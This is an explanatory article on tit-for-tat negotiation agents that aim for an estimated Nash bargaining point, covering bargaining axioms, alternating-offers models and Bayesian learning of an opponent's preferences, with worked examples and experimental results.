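# Tit-for-tat bargaining around an estimated Nash point

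## Bargaining with hidden preferences and a deadline

Tit-for-tat bargaining around an estimated Nash point is a family of strategies for software agents that negotiate on someone's behalf. The agent infers what the other side wants from the offers it receives, uses that to estimate the Nash point, and then moves towards that point only as far as the other side does. The Nash point is a balanced deal, the one that maximises the product of what the two parties gain over having no agreement. *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) describes the main example, an agent called Nice Tit for Tat. The agent reached the finals of the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament in which programs bargain with one another.

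The conditions of that tournament explain much of the design. Two agents negotiate several issues at once. Neither can see how much weight the other gives each issue, and both score zero if time runs out before they agree.

### Taking turns against a clock

The rules for exchanging offers come from economics. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who have to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counterproposal. Negotiation researchers call this the alternating-offers protocol. In one version of the model, each player has a fixed cost for every period that passes, which gives both a reason to settle. Rubinstein proved that if player 1 has the lower cost, player 1 taking the whole pie is the only division consistent with both players reasoning correctly at every stage. A player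 has to know both costs to work this out.

In automated negotiation, agents still take turns making offers, but they don't know each other's preferences. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) formalizes this setting. The agents negotiate over a fixed list of issues, such as price and delivery, each with a range of possible values. An outcome assigns one value to every issue. An offer (or bid) is always a complete outcome, so a seller cannot settle the price first and leave delivery until later. On its turn, an agent either accepts the current offer or makes another. Time runs from 0 to 1, and if the agents have no agreement at time 1, both get 0.

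In ANAC, agents have three minutes of real time to negotiate. Because the limit is on time rather than the number of offers, a slow program gets fewer turns, and neither side can tell exactly how many exchanges remain. To reach a deal, one agent has to accept an offer before the deadline. Accepting early may mean missing a better offer, but waiting too long may leave an agent with nothing.

### Public outcomes, private utilities

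*GENIUS* (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2012) describes the software environment on which the organisers built the competition. Both parties know every possible outcome, but each keeps its preferences private. A utility function represents those preferences by giving each outcome a number from 0 to 1. The environment came with seven negotiation domains, with three to ten issues each. The largest, AMPO versus City, comes from the work of the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa and allows more than seven million agreements.

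Nobody could fill in seven million utilities by hand, and GENIUS relies on a simpler form, additive utility. A party gives each issue a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and scores each possible value of an issue between 0 and 1. The utility of an outcome ω is then a weighted sum:

U(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + w₂e₂(ω₂) + … + wₙeₙ(ωₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of issue i, and eᵢ(ωᵢ) is the score of the value that ω assigns to that issue. The formula assumes that issues do not interact, so fast delivery adds the same amount whether the price is high or low. Many real purchases violate this assumption, but it lets an outsider estimate a party's preferences by guessing only a modest number of weights and scores.

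For example, a seller, A, and a buyer, B, might have to agree on a price (high, mid or low) and a delivery time (late, medium or fast). On each issue, A scores the options 1, 0.5 and 0 in the order listed, and B scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. A cares more about price, with weights of 2/3 on price and 1/3 on delivery, and B cares more about delivery, with the weights reversed. Mid price with fast delivery is worth 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3 to A and 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6 to B. If they reach no deal, both get 0.

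| Price | Delivery | Utility for A | Utility for B | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Late | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| High | Medium | 5/6 | 1/3 | Yes |
| High | Fast | 2/3 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Mid | Late | 2/3 | 1/6 | No |
| Mid | Medium | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| Mid | Fast | 1/3 | 5/6 | Yes |
| Low | Late | 1/3 | 1/3 | No |
| Low | Medium | 1/6 | 2/3 | No |
| Low | Fast | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without making the other worse off. Five of the nine outcomes are on it. The obvious compromise, mid price with medium delivery, is not, because it gives each side 1/2, while high price with fast delivery gives each side 2/3. In the latter, A gets all it wants on price and B gets all it wants on delivery.

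This gain exists only because the weights differ. Had B also put 2/3 on price, the two utilities would add up to 1 in every row, and one side could gain only at the other's expense. Baarslag and colleagues call this strong opposition, and they included one domain with it among the four in their experiments. The smallest of the four, the sale of a laptop, has three issues with three values each, which gives 27 outcomes, not many more than the example here.

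Each agent knows the nine outcomes and its own utilities, but not the other's utilities. A can guess some of B's preferences, since buyers generally like low prices and quick delivery. Lin and colleagues call an issue predictable when an agent can guess such general properties of the other side's scores without knowing the scores themselves. The weights B gives to price and delivery are harder to guess. Without them, A cannot tell whether B would prefer a high price with fast delivery to the compromise in the middle, which B would not do if it cared more about price than delivery.

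The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the parties get without a deal, here (0, 0). Each party's utility at that point is its reservation value, and it should refuse any offer worth less. A's reservation value is 0, so there is no outcome it should refuse. Low price with medium delivery is worth only 1/6 to A, but that is still better than no deal. If another buyer offered A terms worth 0.4, A should turn down four of the nine outcomes. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, argue that an agent with a good alternative can take more risk and hold out for higher utilities, because failing to agree need not hurt it.

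If the agents have no alternative to a deal, the deadline favours whoever gives way last. If B repeats its offer of low price and medium delivery until the final second, A does better to accept it and get 1/6 than to get 0. An agent that always gives way can be exploited like this, but if neither agent gives way, both get nothing. A reciprocating agent tries to avoid both outcomes by making concessions only in return for the other side's. A concession is an offer worth less to the agent making it than its earlier offers. The idea of reciprocating comes from a much simpler game.

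### Tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used, each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other scores 0. A player scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. Repeating the game changes the incentives because players can respond to each other's earlier choices.

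Axelrod ran two tournaments of the repeated game with programs submitted by academics and computer hobbyists, with 14 entries in the first and 63 strategies in the second. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. In their tit-for-tat paper, Baarslag and colleagues attribute its robustness to three features. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first, and provocable, meaning that it retaliates immediately when the opponent defects. It is also forgiving, because after retaliating once it cooperates again if the opponent does.

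The limits of that record became clearer when Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs to run again, in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Across 25,000 reruns, tit for tat won about 63% of the time. Most of the remaining wins went to Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat that can break out of cycles of mutual retaliation. The average cooperation rate in the field was 75%. Entrants already knew how well tit for tat had done in the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it.

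Tit for tat lost its lead under harsher conditions. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of flipping by accident, average cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. In a field of 272 strategies without such accidents, none of the original entries finished higher than 16th. Tit for tat therefore does best when the other players also reciprocate and moves come out as intended, but a bargaining agent can't count on either condition.

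### Why the rule is hard to carry over

Copying an opponent's move literally makes no sense in bargaining. If B offers a low price with fast delivery and A repeats the offer, A has in effect agreed to it. A can instead make a move of similar size in the other direction, but it needs a way to measure size. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player has only two moves, but a bargaining agent can give a lot, a little, or almost nothing while appearing to move.

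Retaliation is also weaker in bargaining than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the victim of a defection loses points at once. A stingy offer doesn't directly reduce the other side's score, because scores depend only on the final agreement. It does harm by using up time and making a breakdown more likely, and a breakdown hurts both parties. Once the deal is done, there is no later round in which to punish an opponent. Bargaining agents also know the deadline from the start, whereas Axelrod kept the length of the matches from the players in his second tournament so that nobody could exploit a known last round.

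The greatest difficulty is that the size of a move depends on whose utility function is used to measure it. As Baarslag and colleagues observe, an agent could call an opponent's move nice because the opponent gave up some of its own utility, or because the agent itself now gets more. The two measures can rank the same moves differently. Suppose B opens with its favourite outcome, low price and fast delivery. A step to medium delivery would lower B's utility by 1/3 and raise A's by 1/6. A step to mid price would lower B's utility by 1/6 and raise A's by 1/3. To A, the price step looks twice as generous as the delivery step, though B gives up half as much.

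Suppose B takes the step that loses it less utility and offers mid price with fast delivery, worth 5/6 to itself and 1/3 to A. A holds firm, and B decides to lower its own utility to 2/3. It can do so with either high price and fast delivery or low price and medium delivery. B cannot see A's utilities, so it has no reason to prefer either. But the first would double A's utility to 2/3, while the second would halve it to 1/6. If A judges offers only by its own utility, it will treat the first as a large concession and punish the second as a defection, even though B meant it as a step towards agreement.

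The effect resembles that of the accidental moves in Knight and colleagues' noisy tournament, except that here B makes the move it intended and A misreads it. Such misreadings can happen more often than one move in a hundred, and an agent that responds in kind to each of them can lose a deal that both sides wanted.

An agent in A's position must therefore choose an outcome to aim for, though it can only guess what each outcome is worth to B. It must decide how far to move in reply to a concession, though it cannot observe how much B gave up. It must also decide when to accept an offer, given that the next one may be better but the deadline may come first.

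## The Nash bargaining solution as a target

Nice Tit for Tat aims for the Nash point. If an outcome is worth u_A to one party and u_B to the other, and no deal is worth d_A and d_B, the Nash point is the outcome with the largest value of

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

The search covers only outcomes that leave neither party worse off than no deal. In the example, both disagreement utilities are 0, so the product is u_A × u_B. High price with fast delivery is the Nash point because it has the largest product, 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 0.44. High price with medium delivery and mid price with fast delivery each have a product of 5/18, about 0.28, and the compromise of mid price and medium delivery has a product of 1/4.

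Maximising the product favours balanced deals but does not require equal ones. Moving from the Nash point to mid price with fast delivery would raise B's utility by a quarter but halve A's, so the product would fall. An outcome that gives one party nothing beyond its disagreement utility has a product of 0, however much the other party gains.

The Nash point is easy to confuse with a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose A and B simultaneously name the utility they want. If some outcome gives both what they asked for, they get it, and otherwise they get 0. If A asks for 5/6 and B asks for 1/3, neither can ask for more without losing the deal, so the demands form an equilibrium. The same holds for all five outcomes on the Pareto frontier, but only one of them is the Nash point.

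### The axioms and why they lead to the product

According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, economists had long thought that the outcome of bargaining depended on a vague notion of bargaining ability. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, instead listed conditions that an agreement between two rational people should meet, and proved that only one agreement meets them all. In modern terms there are four:

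1. Efficiency: the parties do not settle on an outcome if another would give both of them more.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the two parties leaves the set of possible utility pairs unchanged, both get the same utility.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they would still choose it after some of the other outcomes dropped out.
4. Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them including the disagreement utility, does not change the agreement.

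Nash listed only the first three as assumptions about the agreement. Scale invariance came from his theory of utility, in which the numbers represent a person's choices between risky prospects. If one set of numbers fits those choices, so does any positive rescaling of it.

Nash also assumed that the parties could agree on a lottery, such as tossing a coin to decide between two deals. This makes the set of possible utility pairs convex, meaning that a straight line between any two pairs in the set stays inside it.

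The proof starts by rescaling both parties' utilities so that the pair with the largest product becomes (1, 1). In the example, this means multiplying every utility by 3/2. After rescaling, no possible pair adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1) that gave it a small enough probability would have a product above 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product.

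All possible pairs therefore lie on or below the line u_A + u_B = 2. Nash drew a square around them, symmetric about the line u_A = u_B, with one side on u_A + u_B = 2. If every pair in the square were possible, symmetry and efficiency would require the parties to choose (1, 1). The actual set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives they must still choose it. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the outcome with the largest product.

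### Do irrelevant alternatives matter?

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of the four axioms. Nash defended it by imagining two people who would settle on a certain outcome if every outcome were available. He argued that they should be willing to agree in advance to rule out some of the others, since they would not choose them anyway.

The objection is that an outcome nobody chooses can still affect what a party can reasonably ask for. Suppose a regulation requires the high price, so A and B negotiate only over delivery. Three outcomes remain, worth (1, 0), (5/6, 1/3) and (2/3, 2/3). The Nash point is still high price with fast delivery. That deal was a compromise for both sides when all nine outcomes were available, but now it gives B the best remaining outcome and A the worst.

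Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition, and the resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution. Under this condition, if a change in the available outcomes lets one party do at least as well as before for every utility the other might get, that party should not end up with less. Their solution gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could have made, and makes that fraction as high as possible. With the price fixed at high, A could gain at most 1 and B at most 2/3. If lotteries are possible, each gets three quarters of its maximum, 3/4 for A and 1/2 for B, which they can achieve by tossing a coin between fast and medium delivery.

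The Nash point can violate monotonicity. If a tenth outcome, worth 1 to A and 0.6 to B, is added to the original nine, it becomes the Nash point because its utility product of 0.6 is the highest. B's utility then drops from 2/3 to 0.6, even though B has lost no options. With lotteries, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would instead raise both parties from 2/3 to 5/7, about 0.71. Rationality alone does not determine which of the two axioms to accept, so an agent's designer has to choose.

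### How much the choice of solution matters

Baarslag and colleagues tested rules for accepting offers in four domains. The two solutions coincide in two of these domains and differ in the other two. In Itex–Cypress, a maker of bicycle parts negotiates with a bicycle builder. England–Zimbabwe concerns tobacco control, and in Grocery two people with different tastes shop together.

| Domain | Outcomes | Opposition | Nash point | Kalai–Smorodinsky point |
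|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 27 | Weak | (1.00, 0.82) | (0.87, 0.87) |
| Itex–Cypress | 180 | Strong | (0.72, 0.67) | (0.72, 0.67) |
| England–Zimbabwe | 576 | Medium | (0.91, 0.73) | (0.82, 0.79) |
| Grocery | 1,600 | Medium | (0.84, 0.90) | (0.84, 0.90) |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky points differ most in Laptop. At the Nash point, one side gets the maximum utility of 1. Moving to the Kalai–Smorodinsky point would lower that side's utility by 0.13 and raise the other's by only 0.05. Two agents that aimed for different solutions would each treat the other's demands as too high. In Itex–Cypress and Grocery, the two solutions give the same target.

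Two simpler rules maximise the sum of the utilities or, in the egalitarian solution, the smaller of the two gains. In Laptop, the Nash point has the largest sum, 1.82. Neither utility exceeds 1, so (1 − u_A)(1 − u_B) cannot be negative, and the sum of the utilities is therefore at most 1 plus their product. The largest product is 0.82, so no sum can exceed 1.82. Under the egalitarian rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky point is better than the Nash point because its smaller utility is 0.87 rather than 0.82.

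The deal with the largest sum of gains does not always have the largest product of gains, as Nash's example shows. Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money, and each values a bundle at the sum of its parts. At the Nash point, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

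### Utilities that nobody can compare

The sum and the egalitarian rule both require a common unit for the two parties' utilities. A utility function shows which outcomes, and which lotteries over outcomes, a party prefers. It does not show whether B's satisfaction with fast delivery is greater than A's satisfaction with a high price. GENIUS puts both parties on a scale from 0 to 1, but that is only a convention. Dividing all of B's utilities by 3 would describe the same preferences, yet it changes what two of the four rules recommend:

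| Rule | B's utilities as given | B's utilities divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product (Nash) | High price, fast delivery | High price, fast delivery |
| Equal fractions of the largest possible gains (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | High price, fast delivery | High price, fast delivery |
| Largest minimum gain (egalitarian) | High price, fast delivery | Mid price, fast delivery |
| Largest sum | High price, fast delivery | High price, late delivery |

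Dividing B's utilities by 3 divides every product by 3, so the ranking of the products stays the same. This helps an agent that has to infer the other side's preferences. A may learn from B's offers that B cares twice as much about delivery as about price. The offers don't reveal how B's units compare with A's, but the Nash point doesn't depend on that comparison.

The Nash point does depend on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose another seller will supply B on terms worth 0.6 to B if the deadline passes without a deal. B's gain from high price with fast delivery is then only 2/3 − 0.6, or about 0.07, and the product of the gains is about 0.04. With mid price and fast delivery, B's gain is about 0.23 and the product is about 0.08, so this becomes the Nash point, and A's utility there is 1/3 instead of 2/3. The switch happens once B's alternative is worth more than 1/2. A will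 aim for the wrong outcome if it doesn't know about the other seller, and B would benefit from making A believe there is another seller when there isn't.

In the alternating-offers models that Binmore and colleagues surveyed in 1989, the disagreement point is what the parties get if they go on disagreeing or if some outside event ends the talks. For a union negotiating wages, that is its members' income during a strike. By contrast, an outside offer that a party can take at any time matters only if it is worth more than that party's share at the Nash point. If B could leave for terms worth 0.6, A could ignore the threat, because B would do better to stay and get 2/3.

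### When the parties cannot use lotteries

Agents in ANAC cannot propose a lottery between outcomes, so the possible utility pairs are separate points rather than a convex set. This does not change the Nash point in the example. The five outcomes on the frontier lie on two straight lines that meet at high price with fast delivery, and no lottery has a larger product than the Nash point.

If that outcome were unavailable, high price with medium delivery and mid price with fast delivery would tie with a product of 5/18. A prefers the first and B the second, so if each agent broke the tie in its own favour, they would aim for different outcomes. Tossing a coin between the two would give each side an expected utility of 7/12, about 0.58, and a product of about 0.34. Nash allowed for agreements settled by chance in this way.

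The axioms and the product can also select different outcomes when lotteries are impossible. The eight remaining outcomes are symmetric, since swapping the parties' utilities produces the same set of pairs. Symmetry therefore requires equal utilities. The best such outcome is mid price with medium delivery, which is worth 1/2 to each party and is efficient now that high price with fast delivery is gone. But its product is 1/4, less than 5/18. Negotiation researchers who define the Nash point of a finite domain as the outcome with the largest product are therefore using a convention that Nash's proof does not fully support. The discrepancy is usually small when many outcomes lie close together along the frontier.

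### Why bargaining might end at the Nash point

The axioms describe an agreement but not the offers that lead to it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. In his 1953 version of the model, which Binmore and colleagues describe in their survey, both parties name their demands at once. This game has many equilibria, but Nash made the parties slightly unsure which pairs of demands were compatible, so that asking for a little more slightly raises the risk of no deal. As the uncertainty shrinks, any equilibrium in which the parties still have a chance of agreeing approaches the Nash point.

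The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that when two offers conflict, the party less willing to risk a breakdown should concede. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, showed that this rule leads to the Nash point.

Suppose A proposes high price with fast delivery and B proposes mid price with fast delivery. A can accept B's proposal and get 1/3, or hold out for 2/3 and risk getting 0. Holding out is worthwhile for A if the chance of a breakdown is below 1/2. B can accept 2/3 or hold out for 5/6, so it should accept at most a 1/5 chance of a breakdown. B concedes because it has less to gain from holding out.

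In general, let x be A's proposal and y be B's, with both disagreement utilities at 0. The highest risk that A should accept is 1 − u_A(y)/u_A(x), and for B it is 1 − u_B(x)/u_B(y). A's limit is lower than B's exactly when

u_A(x) × u_B(x) < u_A(y) × u_B(y)

So the party whose proposal has the smaller product concedes. If its new offer has a larger product than its opponent's, the opponent has to concede next. The process can continue until one of them proposes the Nash point, after which the rule never requires that party to move again.

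Zeuthen's rule does not follow from self-interest alone. Binmore and colleagues point out that if both parties must decide at the same time whether to concede or hold out, the game has three equilibria. The rule selects one of them, and Harsanyi needed additional principles of rationality to justify that selection. If A expects B to hold out, A's best response is to concede, even when Zeuthen's rule requires B to concede.

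Rubinstein's alternating-offers model gives a stronger argument, because it derives the result from what each party would do at every turn. With the fixed cost of delay described earlier, the party with the lower cost can take everything. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) considers two other reasons to settle. The parties may prefer an earlier deal, or they may fear that talks will break down. In both cases, as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, the equilibrium approaches the Nash point, provided the utilities and disagreement point are chosen suitably.

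The case of breakdown is easy to follow. Suppose that after every rejected offer, talks collapse with probability p and both parties get 0. A should accept an offer from B if it is worth at least 1 − p times what A would get from its own next offer, and B reasons in the same way. In equilibrium each party offers the other just enough to make it accept. If A's offer is x and B's is y, then

u_A(y) = (1 − p) × u_A(x) and u_B(x) = (1 − p) × u_B(y)

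It follows that the two offers have the same product, u_A(x) × u_B(x) = u_A(y) × u_B(y). They lie on either side of the Nash point and approach it as p falls. In the example with lotteries, if p is 10%, A would ask for 0.69 and leave B 0.62, while B would propose the reverse. If p is 1%, the two figures are 0.669 and 0.662, so it hardly matters who goes first.

Unequal patience changes the result. If two players are dividing a dollar, and delay reduces its value twice as fast for B as for A, A's share approaches two thirds as the time between offers shrinks. The argument also holds only if the parties can adjust outcomes finely. In an example from Binmore and colleagues, players can split a dollar only into whole cents. If waiting one round reduces a deal's value to each player by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium.

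### What private information changes

Nash assumed that each party "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". That assumption is false by design in automated negotiation, and neither Zeuthen's argument nor Rubinstein's works as intended without it. In Zeuthen's argument, A cannot calculate how much risk B should accept, and B has a reason to exaggerate it. In Rubinstein's model, A would not know which offers B would accept.

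Offers also become signals. Binmore and colleagues explain that a party in a weak position may bargain as a strong one would, hoping for the same deal. Even when the only secret is whether one party's cost of delay is high or low, there can be many equilibria, some with long delays. A rational opponent might therefore reject the Nash point several times before accepting it, or settle on different terms.

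Efficiency is not guaranteed either. Binmore and colleagues discuss a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about a seller and a buyer who each know privately what an item is worth to them. If their possible valuations overlap, no voluntary procedure can ensure that they trade whenever both would benefit, because each can gain by misrepresenting their valuation. When both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the procedure with the largest expected gains leads to a trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The theorem is about the sale of a single item, so it doesn't directly cover a negotiation over several issues, but negotiators there also have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences.

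The deadline is another problem because it favours whoever concedes last. Baarslag and colleagues removed the discount factors from their domains, so a late deal was worth as much as an early one. Nothing in the rules pushes the agents towards the Nash point, where each gets 2/3. If A knew B's preferences and could be sure of making the last offer, it could hold out for high price with medium delivery and get 5/6.

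Fatima, Kraus and Wooldridge consider the axiomatic approach less suited to designing negotiating agents than game-theoretic models of the bargaining process or practical heuristics. Nice Tit for Tat takes only its target from the axioms and uses a heuristic, reciprocity, to approach it. A must estimate B's utilities before it can compute the target.

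## Learning the opponent's preferences by Bayesian updating

A's only evidence about B's preferences is the offers that B makes. With Bayesian updating, A starts with a list of utility functions B might have and assigns each a probability. After each offer from B, A raises the probability of the functions that fit the offer well and lowers that of the others. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) shows how an agent can do this for several issues at once, within a single negotiation and without any record of earlier ones.

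### From a single price to several issues

*Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) applied the idea earlier to a single number, the lowest price a supplier would accept. In its worked example, the buyer considers minimums of $100 and $90 equally likely and believes that suppliers usually ask for about 17% more than their minimum. It therefore gives an asking price of $117 a probability of 0.30 if the minimum is $100, but only 0.05 if the minimum is $90. When the supplier asks for $117, the probability that the minimum is $100 rises from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 85.7%. A buyer that always offers its average estimate of the minimum would then raise its offer from $95 to $98.57.

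Zeng and Sycara also simulated 500 negotiations over a price between 0 and 100, all with room for a deal. They scored each deal by the product of the two sides' gains, divided by the square of the distance between their reservation prices. The highest possible score is 0.25, which the parties reach by agreeing on the price midway between their reservation prices. Since utility was linear in price, this midpoint is also the Nash point.

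| Who learns | Average score | Proposals exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither side | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

When only the buyer learned, the score was the lowest of the three, but the buyer did better than when both sides learned. Zeng and Sycara suspected that the buyer was exploiting its better estimate of the supplier's limit. An agent can use what it learns about an opponent to take more for itself, so learning alone doesn't lead to a balanced deal.

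When a negotiation covers several issues, A needs to know how B ranks whole outcomes, not just B's reservation price. A has little evidence to go on because negotiations usually take only about 5 to 30 moves to reach an agreement, according to Hindriks and Tykhonov. Tykhonov (2010), in *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies*, rejected neural networks and genetic algorithms for this task because they typically need far more training data. Bayesian updating can start with the first offer, but only if A restricts the preferences it considers.

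### The utility functions that B might have

Hindriks and Tykhonov assume additive utility and restrict both the weights and the scores that the agent considers.

For the weights, the agent considers only the possible orders of importance. If there are n issues, the least important has rank 1 and the most important has rank n. An issue with rank rᵢ gets the weight

wᵢ = 2rᵢ / (n(n + 1))

The division makes the weights add up to 1. Four issues would have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, in some order. With two issues the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, so one of A's two possible rankings matches B's real weights exactly.

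This match comes from the choice of example. If B put 0.9 on delivery and 0.1 on price, A would still have to choose between 1/3 and 2/3, so it would underestimate how much B cares about delivery. Hindriks and Tykhonov accept this because earlier research had argued that the order of the weights is usually enough to find good trade-offs. Tykhonov adds that whether the order is enough depends on how the agent uses the model. An agent needs only the order of B's preferences to look for the offer B would like best among those worth the same to itself, but it needs the actual numbers if it responds to the size of B's concessions.

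For the scores, the agent considers three shapes:

- Downhill: the lowest value is best and the score falls steadily from there, as with a buyer's view of price.
- Uphill: the highest value is best, as with a seller's view of price.
- Triangular: some value in between is best and the score falls on either side, as when a buyer wants a certain quantity of goods.

The agent can represent other shapes by averaging these. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B's scores for price are downhill (1 for low, 0.5 for mid and 0 for high) or triangular with a peak in the middle (0, 1 and 0). Its estimates are then the averages, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, which match neither shape.

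A complete hypothesis has one ranking of the weights and one scoring function for each issue. The example has two possible rankings and three possible function shapes for each of two issues, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 hypotheses. If A already knows that B wants a low price and fast delivery, and how B scores the options in between, only two hypotheses remain, one for each ranking.

### How an offer changes the probabilities

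B's offers arrive without any indication of what they are worth to B. To learn from them, A needs some expectation of what B is trying to get at each stage. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent opens with its favourite outcome and then concedes over time. In their implementation, the predicted utility of its offer in round t is

u′(bₜ) = 1 − 0.05t

The opening offer is round 0, with a predicted utility of 1. The next should be worth about 0.95 to B, and the one after that about 0.90. B will not follow this schedule exactly, so A treats it as the centre of a normal distribution with spread σ. If hypothesis hⱼ implies that the offer is worth u(bₜ | hⱼ) to B, the likelihood of the offer under that hypothesis is

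P(bₜ | hⱼ) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(u(bₜ | hⱼ) − u′(bₜ))² / (2σ²))

The likelihood is highest when the hypothesis gives the offer exactly the predicted utility, and it falls quickly as the two move apart. Bayes' rule combines it with the probability that A gave the hypothesis before the offer:

P(hⱼ | bₜ) = P(hⱼ) P(bₜ | hⱼ) / Σₖ P(hₖ) P(bₜ | hₖ)

The denominator sums over all hypotheses so that the updated probabilities add up to 1. These become the starting probabilities for the next offer. Before the first offer, A can give every hypothesis the same probability, or favour some if it knows something about buyers in general.

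A can now estimate what any outcome b is worth to B. It calculates the utility of b under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by the current probabilities:

ū(b) = Σⱼ P(hⱼ) Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ(b)

Here wᵢ and eᵢ are the weights and scores under hypothesis hⱼ. A never has to commit to one hypothesis, so even an unlikely one has a small influence on the estimate.

### One update in the example

Suppose A knows B's scoring functions, considers both rankings equally likely and sets σ to 0.1. B opens with low price and fast delivery. This outcome has the top score on both issues, so it is worth 1 to B under either ranking. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and both probabilities stay at 0.5. The same holds in any domain if the opponent opens with its favourite outcome, which reveals the options it likes best but nothing about the weights.

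B then offers mid price with fast delivery. The predicted utility is 0.95.

| | Delivery matters more (true) | Price matters more (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on price and delivery | 1/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Probability before the offer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the offer for B | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Distance from the prediction | 0.117 | 0.283 |
| Likelihood | 2.02 | 0.072 |
| Probability after the offer | 0.97 | 0.03 |

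The likelihoods can exceed 1 because they are densities rather than probabilities, and only their ratio matters. The offer is about 28 times as likely under the true ranking, so that ranking's probability rises to 28/29, or about 0.97. The offer favors this ranking because B gave way on price, and an opponent that concedes in small steps should give way first on the issue it cares about less.

With both rankings equally likely, A estimated B's utility at 0.5 both for high price with fast delivery and for the compromise of mid price and medium delivery, so A could not tell which deal B would prefer. The update raises the first estimate to 0.66 and leaves the second at 0.5. A now has reason to think that B would prefer the first deal, which is also better for A.

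One offer has this much influence only because σ is small. The same offer would raise the probability of the true ranking to only 0.70 if σ were 0.2, and to above 0.9999 if σ were 0.05. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that an agent too certain of the opponent's tactics may learn the wrong preferences, but give no rule for choosing σ.

### Experiments in two domains

To test the model, Hindriks and Tykhonov built it into an agent with a simple bidding strategy. The agent opens with its own favourite outcome. On later turns it considers outcomes worth about as much to it as its previous offer, and proposes the one with the highest estimated utility for the opponent. If none of these would improve the offer for the opponent, it lowers its target utility by a fixed step. In the example, high price with fast delivery and mid price with late delivery are both worth 2/3 to A. After the update, A would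 propose the first because its estimated utility for B is 0.66, compared with 0.17 for the second.

They compared this agent with two others. ABMP bases its concessions only on its own utilities. The Trade-Off strategy uses public knowledge of which options resemble each other to look for offers similar to the opponent's last one, but it treats all issues as equally important to the opponent. They tested the learning agent both with and without initial knowledge of the domain. All the agents faced the same opponent, which used the Trade-Off strategy.

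In the first domain, an employer and an employee negotiate five issues, including salary, and want the same thing on one of them. With domain knowledge, the learning agent made offers almost exactly along the Pareto frontier. Without it, the agent soon learned the scoring functions and then improved its estimates of the weights. Trade-Off made several offers that were worse for both sides than one of its earlier offers, because the two parties cared about different issues. ABMP conceded almost equally on every issue. Only the learning agents reached a deal close to the frontier.

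The second domain concerns the terms of a service. It has four issues with 30 values each, or 810,000 possible outcomes, and the parties want opposite things on every issue. The agents under test played the dealer.

| Dealer's strategy | Utility for the dealer | Utility for the buyer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with domain knowledge | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Bayesian, without domain knowledge | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
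| Trade-Off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| ABMP | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

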